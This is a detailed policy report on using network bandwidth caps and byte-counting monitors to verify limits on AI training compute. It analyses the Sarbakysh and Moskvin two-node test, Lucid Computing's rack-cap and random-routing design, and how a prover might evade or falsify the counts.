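A verifier can't tell from a byte count how many tokens a pod processes per step, how often it exchanges gradients or how much it compresses them. The verifier has to assume the values that would give a prover the most compute per byte it could achieve, and the resulting upper bound on training compute is valid only as long as those assumptions hold.

| Way of training | FLOP per byte sent | Most that a Llama pod can contribute at 125 KB/s |
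|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism with 32-bit gradients, as Meta used | 2.0 × 10^5 | 0.00005% of its normal speed |
| Data parallelism with 16-bit gradients | 3.9 × 10^5 | 0.0001% |
| Fine-tuning 1% of the weights, with no other saving | 2.6 × 10^7 | 0.006% |
| Pipeline parallelism, with as many weights as Llama in each pod | 3.7 × 10^7 | 0.009% |
| Data parallelism with a 100-fold saving | 3.9 × 10^7 | 0.01% |
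| Data parallelism with a 10,000-fold saving | 3.9 × 10^9 | 1% |

The most obvious difficulty is that machines can exchange data infrequently during training. The 10,000-fold allowance is well above the 100-fold saving that Epoch AI reports for a recent version of DiLoCo, but any saving beyond the allowance raises the compute ceiling in proportion. A 100,000-fold saving, for example, would raise the ceiling for the same 250 TB from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have measured the traffic of low-communication training directly, though only between two machines.

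Developers are still improving these methods for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind (2026) presents Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to use idle chips at different sites over internet-scale bandwidth, and reports reaching one training result more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a model to estimate that training with 10^25 FLOP over 100 Mb/s connections would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster. A cap at that speed would therefore deter few governments. But 100 Mb/s is 100 times looser than the 1 Mb/s cap, and is almost exactly the speed a Llama pod needs for low-communication training at full speed, by Scher and Thiergart's calculation.

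The formula also assumes that every weight is used for every token and receives a gradient. Some sparse models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but nearly all their weights receive gradients over a batch. If a model uses a tenth of its weights per token, it performs a tenth as many operations per byte, which makes the verifier's task easier.

Fine-tuning that updates only a few weights has the opposite effect. If a developer trains 1 percent of the weights, the pods exchange gradients for only that 1 percent, so traffic falls by 99 percent. Computation falls by only about a third, because every token still passes through the whole model and the chips skip only the gradient calculations for the frozen weights. This raises the ratio of computation to traffic about 67-fold. Combined with a full 10,000-fold saving, it would let a capped pod work at more than half its normal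 speed, although such a small set of gradients may not compress as well. Partial fine-tuning adapts an existing model, so it does little to undermine a ban on pre-training. The byte count was already of little use for the limit on further training, since a single pod can pass 10^23 FLOP in about three weeks.

Reinforcement learning is harder for a verifier to dismiss, because developers use more and more compute on it. The share of that compute that is inference depends on how many tokens the model generates for each one it trains on. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a study of small models trained to act as sellers, counts two operations per weight for each token generated and six for each token trained on. By that count, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if the model trains once on every token it generates. Generation's share rises to half when the model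 generates three tokens for each one it trains on, and to 90 percent when it generates 27.

Generating the attempts usually takes a larger share of the time than of the operations. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralized training, states in its blog post *RL Post-Training on Macs* that this step often takes more than 90 percent of a run's time. Chips tend to work less efficiently during inference, which Scher and Thiergart illustrate with utilization of 20 percent, against 40 percent for training. A developer can therefore have most of its chips busy with inference even when most of the operations are for weight updates.

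In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a very large future run to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts, which are easier to spread over many sites than pre-training. The number of bytes sent between sites doesn't limit the compute used for this work, so a bandwidth cap alone may barely slow reinforcement learning.

Whether the compute used to generate attempts counts toward a limit is partly a legal question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code all apply to training compute and do not mention inference. The MIRI draft defines training more broadly, and its definition arguably includes the attempts a model learns from. A verifier who reads it that way can't use byte counts to bound this part of a run and has to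 use how much the chips could compute instead. Llama's 16,384 GPUs, running at their training speed, could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, which is 200 times the ban's threshold.

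## The two-node test of byte thresholds

The ceilings calculated so far rest on published figures for other people's hardware, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic on real machines. They built a byte-counting monitor, ran permitted and forbidden work under it, and published the results and their code on 30 July 2026. Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team supervised the project and also co-wrote the Llama calculation behind the 1 Mb/s limit, so the test comes from people close to the proposal.

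### The cluster and the monitor

The experiment used two servers, or nodes, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each node had two Nvidia A100 chips with 80 GB of memory apiece, so it was in effect a pod of two chips. The nodes were joined by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, which can carry 12.5 GB/s in each direction.

A small program on each node read the network counters and exported them every 15 seconds to Prometheus, an open-source database for such measurements. The program recorded the bytes and packets that each node sent and received, the bytes that moved between the node's two chips, and a running total of the bytes sent to the other node. The graphs show five-minute averages, each based on about 20 readings.

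Sarbakysh and Moskvin also wrote a procedure for the two parties. The verifier proposes a limit, by default between 1 and 10 Mb/s, and the prover either accepts it or shows that its inference needs more. The prover then installs the verifier's program and attests that the program covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings. In the prototype, the program ran on the prover's own machines, where the counters would be easy to falsify.

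### What ran on it

For ordinary training, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for 400 steps on a large collection of web text. They did the same kind of training with a small version of Mixtral, a sparse model. They consider the traffic somewhat representative of pre-training, although both runs started from existing models.

These runs used fully sharded data parallelism, which saves memory by storing only part of the model on each chip. The chips have to collect the missing weights from one another during every forward pass and combine gradients during every backward pass. This moves more data than the plain data parallelism in the Llama calculation, which exchanges only gradients.

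The permitted work covered text, images and video. Llama 2 70B ran entirely on one node and answered written instructions in up to 1,024 tokens each. Stable Diffusion XL made images of 1024 by 1024 pixels from short captions, and Wan 2.2 made five-second video clips. The attempt at evasion trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo. The two nodes averaged their weight changes only once every 500 steps, in line with the original paper, *DiLoCo* (2023).

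### The measured traffic

Ordinary training averaged about 1 GB/s between the nodes in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB/s in others. Text inference averaged about 10 KB/s, so training traffic was at least 100,000 times greater. The sparse and dense models produced similar training traffic.

Images came much closer to the limit. At one request every two seconds, image traffic peaked at about 700 KB/s, or roughly 1.4 MB per image. Video produced less traffic than images because the chips took so long to compute each clip that the link was idle most of the time. Scher and Thiergart had been unsure whether pods that handle images and video could work under a cap. In this test, all three kinds of inference stayed below 1 MB/s once the model had loaded.

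These figures depend heavily on the request rate, though. The text server also received one request every two seconds and wrote answers of about 500 words. That is only about 1.5 KB/s of plain English, so prompts and network overhead probably made up most of the 10 KB/s. A busy server would send more text, and a larger pod would make many more images per second. The test shows that images need far more bandwidth per request than text, but not how much a fully loaded image service would need.

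DiLoCo cut the total traffic of the Llama training run from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Traffic changed from a steady 2 GB/s to occasional bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, with long gaps between them. The bursts were still at least 150 times the alert threshold of 1 MB/s, so they triggered the alarm.

The height of the bursts depends on the averaging interval. If this graph shows five-minute averages like the others, a burst of that height contains 45 to 60 GB, and two exchanges account for nearly all the run's traffic. The link could have carried each exchange in a few seconds at close to full speed.

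### A rate limit and an hourly total

Sarbakysh and Moskvin settled on two thresholds. One alert fires when the rate between nodes exceeds 1 MB/s at the end of a 15-second sampling period. The other fires when a node sends more than 2 GB within an hour. For steady traffic, the hourly threshold is stricter because it allows an average of only 0.56 MB/s.

The volume alert uses a cumulative counter, so subtracting one reading from the next gives the total traffic between them, however uneven it was. The rate alert checks traffic only at intervals and misses any burst between two checks. In 15 seconds the test link could carry about 187 GB, more than the whole DiLoCo run sent, so a prover who knew the sampling times could fit an exchange between two of them and never trigger the rate alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge this weakness and point out that the hourly total would still reveal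 the exchange. They consider alerts on volume much more reliable than alerts on momentary rates, which are also noisy.

Faster sampling would help, but it is resource-intensive. Zhang, Liu and Zeng, in *High-Resolution Measurement of Data Center Microbursts*, had to take readings every few tens or hundreds of microseconds to study the bursts in a large production data center, because a port running at 100 Gb/s handles a packet in at most 500 nanoseconds. Readings 100 microseconds apart are 150,000 times as frequent as readings 15 seconds apart. A verifier who needs only the total can avoid the problem.

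The counter can still lose bytes when it restarts. According to Prometheus' *Metric types*, a counter can only rise or return to zero. Volz (2021), in *How Exactly Does PromQL Calculate Rates?*, explains that the software detects the drop and keeps adding, but can't recover bytes counted between the last reading and the restart. This loss would rarely matter in an accidental restart, but a prover could restart the monitor just after a large exchange, so a verifier should treat every restart as a gap in the record. Volz also shows that the software estimates the total for a chosen period by extending the trend between the first and last readings to the edges of the period. With 240 readings an hour, the error is small for steady traffic, and subtracting the raw readings avoids it.

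An hourly total is also harder for a prover to evade than a rate alert, because smoothing traffic lowers the peak without changing the total. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, notes that plain DiLoCo reduces total traffic but leaves the peak as high as before. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, lowers the peak by exchanging different parts of the model at different steps. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) tested this on a model with 1 billion weights. Sending the update in three parts reduced the peak from 35 MB to 11.7 MB but left the number of bytes unchanged, and the final result was almost exactly the same.

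The 1 MB/s figure could also be enforced as a cap, and imprecise sampling would not be a problem for that use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect such a cap to prevent forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. This is clearly right for ordinary training, since sending 10 TB at 1 MB/s takes 116 days, but the DiLoCo run could send its 100 GB in only 28 hours. The cap is also eight times as high as the 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

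### How far DiLoCo was above the limit

The following estimates are this report's own. At 2 GB/s, the baseline run would have needed about 5,000 seconds to move 10 TB. If the DiLoCo run lasted about as long, it moved its 100 GB at an average of 20 MB/s, or 72 GB per hour, which is 36 times the hourly limit. Under a 1 MB/s cap, the same run would have taken about 20 times as long, well short of the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

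The assumption about the run's length is doubtful. Exchanging updates every 500 steps should cut traffic at least 500-fold for the same number of steps, but the measured reduction was only about 100-fold. The DiLoCo run may have covered more steps than the baseline, and if it also lasted three times as long, the margin would fall from 36 to 12. Calculating from a single exchange is more reliable. At 16 bits per value, the update for a model with 8 billion weights is 16 GB, eight times the hourly limit, so the nodes could exchange uncompressed updates only once every eight hours without triggering the alert.

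Plain DiLoCo is therefore easy to detect at this model size, but the test didn't include the compression that people already use in low-communication training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes sending each value in as few as 4 bits. That alone would cut the traffic by a factor of four if the test sent 16 bits per value, or eight if it sent 32.

Other methods reduce traffic much further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights among volunteers connected over the internet. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and exchanged updates every 30 steps, sending only one value in 64. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position. This reduced the size of each update 146-fold compared with sending every value at 32 bits. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B,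 which Meta had trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as many tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

Exchanging updates every 30 steps instead of every 500 offsets part of the saving. The method would send about a ninth as much data per step as the test's DiLoCo run if that run used 32-bit values, and about a quarter as much if it used 16-bit values. The margin of 36 would shrink to about 4 in the first case and about 8 in the second.

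Figures from the Covenant run itself lead to a similar conclusion. A compressed update for 72 billion weights takes up about 2 GB, nearly the whole hourly allowance. A round of training and communication took about 21 minutes, so each participant sent roughly 5.6 GB per hour, a little under three times the limit. A prover could get below the limit by exchanging updates a third as often, though this would probably make the model somewhat worse.

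Incoming traffic would be much easier to detect. Each participant uploaded its own update once but downloaded the updates of all the others, up to 19, which amounts to over 100 GB per hour. The prototype keeps a running total only of the bytes a node sends. This made no difference with two nodes, because each received only what the other sent. In a larger system, a verifier who kept a running total for each direction would catch this arrangement by a wide margin. The prover could respond by changing how the pods combine their updates.

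Pod size also changes the margin, because a pod with more chips completes its steps sooner and exchanges updates more often. A pod of 128 H100s training Llama 3.1 405B at 6.2 seconds per step would send about 210 GB per hour even with Covenant's compression and schedule, which is more than 100 times the limit. But the limit came from a node with two chips, and a larger pod also needs more bandwidth to serve its users.

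### Inference on production clusters

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate the traffic of a larger server, a group of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) at 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU. At two bytes per token, the group moves about 1.4 MB/s, or 5 GB per hour. That is above the 1 MB/s threshold and 11 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart calculated from Llama 3.1. Newer chips and a sparse model process far more tokens per GPU than Scher and Thiergart assumed. Training the same model would still need around 100 GB/s, so a verifier could raise the limit considerably and still catch ordinary training. However, a higher limit would also let compressed training send more data without exceeding it.

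Image services have the same problem. An hour at the test's peak of 700 KB/s would total 2.5 GB and trigger the hourly alert, although the server did nothing forbidden. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adapting limits to the type of content and the request rate. They chose their thresholds from these same runs, partly by looking at the graphs, so the experiment can't show how often the thresholds would raise false alarms on other work.

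The largest gap in the test is inference across several nodes. When a model reads a prompt, it caches intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token it writes. Large services now commonly use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, so the cache has to move between them. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how quickly a server with eight H200 chips produces this cache data. Across six recent models and various prompt lengths, the rate ranged from about 0.1 to 7.5 GB/s. The lowest rate is about 100 times the 1 MB/s threshold, and the highest exceeds any rate that ordinary training produced in the two-node test.

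An hourly allowance of 2 GB would cover few prompts under these conditions. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that the cache for one prompt of about 4,000 tokens is 1.3 GB for Llama 3 70B and 0.27 GB for DeepSeek-V3. The allowance would therefore cover one such prompt an hour for Llama or seven for DeepSeek. Newer designs need less, down to 0.12 GB for Qwen3.5-397B, but that would still allow only 16 prompts an hour.

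Sparse models create another kind of traffic when their parts are on different nodes. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), each exchange between those parts during inference moves a few megabytes. At 1 MB/s, one exchange would take several seconds, and the model needs many exchanges to generate one token.

| Traffic out of one node or pod | Average rate | Volume per hour |
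|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in the test | 2 GB/s | 7,200 GB |
| Cache from one eight-chip server, in *Prefill-as-a-Service* | 0.1 to 7.5 GB/s | 360 to 27,000 GB |
| DiLoCo in the test, if it ran as long as the baseline | 20 MB/s | 72 GB |
| One participant in the Covenant run | 1.6 MB/s | 5.6 GB |
| Text from 72 GPUs, as estimated by Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1.4 MB/s | 5 GB |
| Image generation in the test, if the peak lasted | 0.7 MB/s | 2.5 GB |
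| Hourly limit | 0.56 MB/s | 2 GB |
| Text inference in the test | 0.01 MB/s | 0.04 GB |

A verifier can deal with the cache and the sparse models by measuring at the edge of a pod large enough to hold everything that works on one request. Only prompts and answers then cross the monitored link. This restricts how operators can build their services, but the loss of efficiency may be modest. In a case study, *Prefill-as-a-Service* sent long prompts to a separate cluster of faster chips and processed about 15 percent more requests for the same money. An operator confined to one pod would lose that gain. The larger pod also leaves more room for training inside it.

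Real clusters also have more links to monitor. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training cluster of 504 B200 chips in which each node has 3.2 Tb/s of bandwidth to the other nodes, 32 times as much as in the test. Computation, storage and management each have their own physical network. This separation could help a verifier, because model loading would appear on the storage network and not add to the byte count on the compute network. But the prototype monitored only the main Ethernet connection and the links inside each node, and a prover could send updates over any unmonitored network.

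The experiment also did not include reinforcement learning or fine-tuning that updates only a small share of the weights, both of which need less communication than the training it measured. It also excluded scientific simulations and the many experiments that developers run besides their main training jobs.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the basic mechanism is straightforward to build and withstands simple attempts at evasion, including DiLoCo. They estimate that a software monitor takes a couple of person-weeks to deploy. They call network limits promising but list several major downsides, and say they are fairly confident in their conclusions but less so in the details. For further work, they would first repeat the runs on more realistic hardware, then try basic attacks on the monitor and look for the worst cases, which are production inference that sends unusually much data and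 dangerous training that sends unusually little. The cache measurements already provide a candidate for the first case and the Covenant run provides one for the second, and both can be tested with existing training and serving methods.

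## Lucid Computing's bandwidth caps with random routing

Lucid Computing, a startup that sells verification products, proposes to handle such cases by changing the data center rather than measuring the traffic in more detail. Its design allows a much higher data rate but restricts how much memory each pod has and how data reaches the pod.

In this design, each pod has only the chips, memory and storage it needs to serve models up to a fixed size, and a device on its outside link enforces the bandwidth cap. A router sends every request to a random pod, which makes it hard for pods to pass data to one another. Cameras, custom enclosures and spot inspections protect the equipment and help rule out hidden wireless links.

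The design aims to stop a prover from pre-training models larger than those its pods already serve, a narrower goal than the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. In the main example, the pods serve a model with 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The prover secretly tries to train a model with 60 trillion. Lucid estimates that this run would need at least 350 times the normal time or number of chips.

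### A cap of 1 Gb/s for each rack

The example pod is an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The served model is sparse and uses about 400 billion of its weights for each token, so processing one input token takes about 800 billion operations. At half the company's figure for its rated speed, the rack can process 450,000 input tokens per second. That is 1.8 MB/s of plain text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with a generous allowance for encryption and other overhead.

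Images take 50 to 150 bytes per token the model reads, so a rack that handles mostly images could receive 30 to 60 MB/s. Outgoing traffic is lighter, at 1 to 2 MB/s for written answers and about 10 MB/s for a service that returns long lists of numbers representing documents. Lucid Computing therefore caps traffic at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute, which is at least twice what the busiest legitimate case requires.

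That is 1,000 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart calculated. Text alone needs about 45 times their cap on this faster rack, including overhead. Images multiply that by roughly ten, and the safety margin doubles it. The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so a verifier who kept images out of most pods could set a limit of about 10 MB/s and make secret training about 12 times slower again.

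### Why a larger model needs many racks

Training takes much more memory than inference. At one byte per weight, the served model takes up 6 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB of GPU memory. Training the 60-trillion-weight model would take 480 TB with a memory-saving recipe that uses 8 bytes per weight, or 960 TB at the more usual 16 bytes. A single copy would fill the GPU memory of 36 to 71 racks.

This weakens DiLoCo, which assumes that each group of chips can hold a full copy of the model. Here one copy spans dozens of racks, and the racks must exchange data over capped links for every token.

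The number of racks depends on what counts as memory. If the prover also uses the slower memory attached to the rack's ordinary processors, each rack has 30.5 TB and 16 racks are enough for the economical recipe. NVIDIA lists 37 TB for its newer GB300 rack, which would reduce the number needed to 13. Hidden storage drives would reduce it further, so the company wants inspectors to check storage too.

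### Random routing and the slowdown formula

A prover could split the 60-trillion-weight model across the racks as a pipeline. Each rack would then have to send its results to a rack that holds the next layers, but the design blocks direct connections between racks. The prover would have to hide the results in a response to a fake customer, a program it runs outside the pods, which would send them back as a new request. The router would send that request to a random rack out of at least 100.

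If one rack in 16 holds the right layers, a message needs 16 attempts on average. Each failed attempt uses up part of another rack's incoming allowance. According to Lucid Computing, bundling messages, broadcasting them or relaying them through other racks uses at least as much bandwidth as retrying, though it calls this argument heuristic in its appendix. Storing the whole model on every rack would avoid the problem, but the racks don't have enough memory.

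The appendix combines the cap and the routing penalty in one formula for the minimum slowdown, written here with slightly simpler symbols:

I ≥ τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

- I is the slowdown compared with the same racks without restrictions.
- τ is the number of tokens per second that each rack contributes in unrestricted training, 12,000 in the example.
- S is the number of parts in the pipeline. Each token crosses S − 1 boundaries on the way forward and S − 1 on the way back.
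- b is the number of bytes sent at each crossing, after any compression. The example represents a token with 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, or 32,768 bytes.
- f is the fraction of racks that can use a given message.
- β is the cap in bytes per second.

With 16 parts, training at normal speed would require 12,000 × 30 × 32,768 bytes per second, about 11.8 GB/s, for each rack. The cap lets in 125 MB/s, and only a sixteenth of that (7.8 MB/s) reaches a rack that can use it, so training is about 1,500 times slower than normal. If the prover compresses the traffic fourfold, the slowdown falls to about 370, which the company rounds down to its headline figure of 350.

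The appendix also considers a speculative case with eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model, which represents each token with fewer numbers. The slowdown is then about 140-fold. It rises to about 7,800-fold for a prover who uses only GPU memory and doesn't compress anything.

With a 370-fold slowdown, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10,000 racks (720,000 chips) about four years. The company estimates that diverting those racks would cost $50 billion to $100 billion. With a 140-fold slowdown, the same racks would need about a year and a half, which a determined government might accept.

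These slowdowns are about twice as high as they should be, because the appendix overstates the rack's speed. It uses NVIDIA's figure of 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which assumes a format in which half the numbers are zero. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* gives 5 quadrillion per chip for ordinary calculations, or 360 quadrillion per rack. Correcting this halves the headline slowdown to about 190 and the speculative floor to 70. It doesn't shorten the four years, because the capped links determine how long the secret run takes. Only the unrestricted run used for comparison becomes slower. Legitimate traffic also halves, so a verifier could restore the original ratios by halving the cap.

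### Compression and control of the router

The appendix treats eightfold compression as unproven for pre-training at frontier scale, and cites a method tested only in fine-tuning. Later experiments with small models compressed traffic much further. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 100-fold compression of pipeline traffic in models with billions of weights, over links as slow as 80 Mb/s. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a public training run that used this method and calls pipeline training over slow networks "now well established".

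In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights from scratch while sending 32 numbers per token between layers instead of 4,096. After 26 billion tokens, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 21.77, compared with 21.75 for an uncompressed model. The comparison favors compression somewhat, because the compressed model used a newer optimizer that also speeds up uncompressed training. In a separate speed test, eight chips connected at 80 Mb/s processed about as many tokens per second with compression as they did at 10 Gb/s without it.

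Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* that the earlier subspace method loses much more accuracy than its inventors reported. The paper's own method compressed traffic 16-fold in a model with 150 million weights and increased the prediction error only slightly.

In the appendix's formula, 16-fold compression would reduce the slowdown from 1,500 to about 94, and 100-fold compression would reduce it to 15. At 100-fold, 10,000 racks could finish the 10^27 FLOP run in about two months instead of four years. Nobody has shown that such compression works on a model this large. The 60-trillion-weight model is 30,000 times as large as the one in the ResBM experiment, and compression errors can build up as data passes through more parts of a pipeline. Still, if the prover could match the most favorable published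 results, the slowdown could fall below the 140-fold floor.

Several copies of a pipeline also have to share gradients, and the appendix assumes in the prover's favor that this adds no overhead. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) suggests that the assumption is plausible. In models of up to 1 billion weights, combining compressed pipelines with infrequent, compressed gradient exchanges degraded training only modestly.

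The routing penalty also disappears if the prover can decide which racks are behind which router. It could give a group of 100 or more racks the same part of the model, so every random choice within the group would be correct. The slowdown would fall to between 90 and 220 without compression and to about 25 with it. Lucid Computing considers this the most important remaining risk and recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After each reshuffle, a rack would need 30 to 70 hours to load a different part of the model through its capped link.

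Judging by the company's own numbers, a weekly reshuffle would not be the serious obstacle the company suggests. All the racks in a group would need the same data, so random routing would hardly slow the reloading. A prover with at least 1,600 racks, enough to give each of the 16 parts its own group, could reload in under three days and train for the other four. With fourfold compression, the run would be only about 40 times slower than normal. A daily reshuffle would prevent this, because the racks could not finish reloading before the next one.

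| Case | Slowdown at the appendix's rack speed | Slowdown at the corrected speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 trillion weights, GPU memory only, no compression | 7,800 | 3,900 |
| 60 trillion weights, all fast memory, no compression | 1,500 | 750 |
| The same with fourfold compression | 370 | 190 |
| Eightfold compression and a narrow model | 140 | 70 |
| Fourfold compression, 12 trillion weights | 75 | 37 |
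| Fourfold compression, 60 trillion weights, prover regroups racks after weekly reshuffles | 40 | 20 |
| 100-fold compression, 60 trillion weights | 15 | 8 |

### Models that fit in one pod

The protection weakens quickly as the secret model gets smaller. A model with 12 trillion weights, twice the size of the one served, would need only four racks per copy, so more racks could use any given message and each token would cross fewer boundaries between racks. If the model has the same width and uses the same share of its weights per token, fourfold compression gives a slowdown of a factor of about 75. A model that fits in one rack has no boundaries to cross, so the formula gives no slowdown.

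Lucid Computing says its estimates exclude such models, as well as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod. It leaves these to a second phase based on recomputation, but adds that the cap and router would still prevent these runs from spreading efficiently over many pods. This claim is doubtful for low-communication training. The 10,000-fold reduction in communication that Scher and Thiergart allow for gives 3.9 × 10^9 FLOP per byte, so a link of 125 MB/s could support 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. That is more than three times what the rack can compute during training, even before the prover compresses the traffic further.

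Random routing would do little to stop this kind of training either. In data parallelism, every rack needs the same averaged update, so a message is useful wherever the router sends it. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs 3 to 6.5 TB of memory for training, which fits easily in one rack. If the saving held for 100 copies, 100 racks could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. A single rack could do so in about 80 days without sending any gradients. The cap would restrict sparse models more. One that uses a fifteenth of its weights per token, as the served model does, would train at about a quarter of its normal speed.

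A 1 Gb/s cap therefore can't replace a 1 Mb/s cap in an agreement that limits total training compute, since Rahman estimates that even a 100 Mb/s cap would only triple the cost of a large run. The 1 Gb/s cap makes sense only for a rule against models so large that each copy must be divided among many pods, and it wouldn't work without the limits on memory and routing.

### Pods that can only do inference

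The restrictions would change how developers build their services. Pods may only run inference, which Lucid Computing calls the design's most burdensome requirement. A pod may receive requests and return answers, but it may not browse the web, run code or connect to a database. If a model needs a web search, it outputs a request for one, and a program outside the pod runs the search and sends the result back through the router as a new request.

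The new request will probably reach a different pod, which has no record of the conversation, so the program must resend the entire conversation and the pod must process it all again. Suppose an AI agent makes 50 requests while its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. The pods would process about 2.5 million tokens, 25 times as many as if one pod had kept its earlier work. The cap calculation allows for the extra traffic, but the operator must still pay for the extra computation.

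The company expects text generation, classification and document search to need relatively few changes. Interactive debugging, fine-tuning and research on custom software would be much harder. Random routing could also overload some pods while others are idle. One possible remedy is to let a busy pod stop receiving new requests for about 10 seconds. The verifier would have to limit the use of these pauses, because a prover could use them to steer messages toward particular pods.

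Updating a model would also be slow. Loading a 6 TB model at the capped rate takes more than 13 hours, compared with the 75 days for Llama at 1 Mb/s.

In return, the prover keeps its weights and users' requests private, and commodity network hardware is enough to enforce the cap. Each side could build its own device, with the two connected in series, so neither has to trust the other's.

### Plans for a test

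Lucid Computing had not built or red-teamed the design when it published it. Anthropic's Claude generated the analysis in the numerical appendix, and parts of it look lightly edited. It still contains a suggestion to correct a figure in the main text. But anyone can check its formula and enter different assumptions, as the calculations above do.

The company also has a commercial interest in this kind of agreement. One of its products, described in Lucid's *AI Passports*, is a signed certificate that an AI application is running in a verified secure environment. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the company raised $13 million in November 2026, rents out computing power together with verification, and plans to spend part of the money on a dedicated verification cluster.

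Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month test on two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will run real work with a traffic shaper and random routing installed. The institute's red team will choose its attacks without showing the company its plan, and the results will be made public even if they are negative. The attacks include hidden network routes and flooding. One target of the test is to detect traffic above the approved limit. The company had published no results by early December 2026.

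Two servers are enough to test whether an attacker can bypass the equipment, but not to test the main slowdown estimate. With only two pods, a random choice is correct half the time, whereas the design relies on groups of at least 100. Sixteen H100s are also too few to test whether a 60-trillion-weight model would tolerate 16-fold or 100-fold compression. Lucid Computing acknowledges that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices on the links and making sure inspectors can trust how each one was installed.

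## Whether the count itself can be trusted

Lucid Computing's worry about how inspectors can trust each device applies to every scheme based on byte counts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list simplicity among the method's main advantages, because there are few ways to attack a simple monitor. But their procedure still needs the prover to guarantee that the monitor covers every link out of the pod and that nobody has altered the readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* similarly requires that the prover can't tamper with recorded traffic used as evidence.

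A cryptographic signature can help detect altered readings, but not links that have no counter. A genuine counter can sign an accurate total for its own cable while a second, unmetered cable carries the gradients. It is therefore easier to verify that a byte total is authentic than that it covers all the traffic.

A prover can't hide much data on a link with an honest counter. Encryption barely changes the volume, and a meter that counts whole packets also counts data hidden in their headers. The prover could still send information through the timing of packets. Suppose a 400 Gb/s link carries only 1 Mb/s of traffic, all in the smallest possible Ethernet packets. The timing of each packet can convey about 20 bits, and the packet itself takes up 672 bits on the link, so the prover can send only about 3 percent more than the meter records.

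### Servers, network cards and switches

Counting bytes is cheapest in software on the prover's own servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" and think an average developer could easily mask violations. They suggest it mainly as a way for companies in one country to build confidence, with better-protected versions to follow.

One improvement is to have secure hardware sign a statement of which software is running. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the secure environments in existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A prover that extracted the signing key could sign a false total.

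Network cards already count bytes in hardware, and Konishi and colleagues used such counters to find the busiest minutes of their training jobs. Some cards, called data processing units (DPUs), also have their own processors. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes the BlueField-3 DPU as a 400 Gb/s device that can isolate networking and security tasks from the server's other work. This isolation would make it harder for a program on the server to change the count. But the prover's administrators still manage the card unless the verifier controls its firmware and keys.

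Switches provide a second reading of the same traffic. If a card reports that it sent 10 GB, the switch port at the other end of the cable should report receiving about 10 GB. A prover who falsifies one reading has to falsify the other to match. This check is useful if the verifier supplies one of the two devices, but not if the prover controls both. Switches also don't count traffic on cables that connect two pods directly.

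The number of counters adds to the difficulty. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists 72 network cards for traffic between servers and another 36 for requests and other outside traffic in one rack of 72 GB200 chips. At that rate, the 10,000 racks in Lucid Computing's example would have more than a million cards. Lenovo describes further connections in the newer GB300 rack, including management ports, a management switch and slots for additional high-speed cards.

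### Limiters and slow connections

A separate device on the pod's outside link avoids most of this counting. The verifier can supply the device, and if all the pod's traffic has to pass through it, the readings inside the pod no longer matter. The device needs only the length of each packet, so the prover can encrypt everything before it gets there. Reporting one eight-byte total per hour would produce only 70 KB a year, which is far too little to smuggle out a model and little enough for the prover to check every number the device sends to the verifier.

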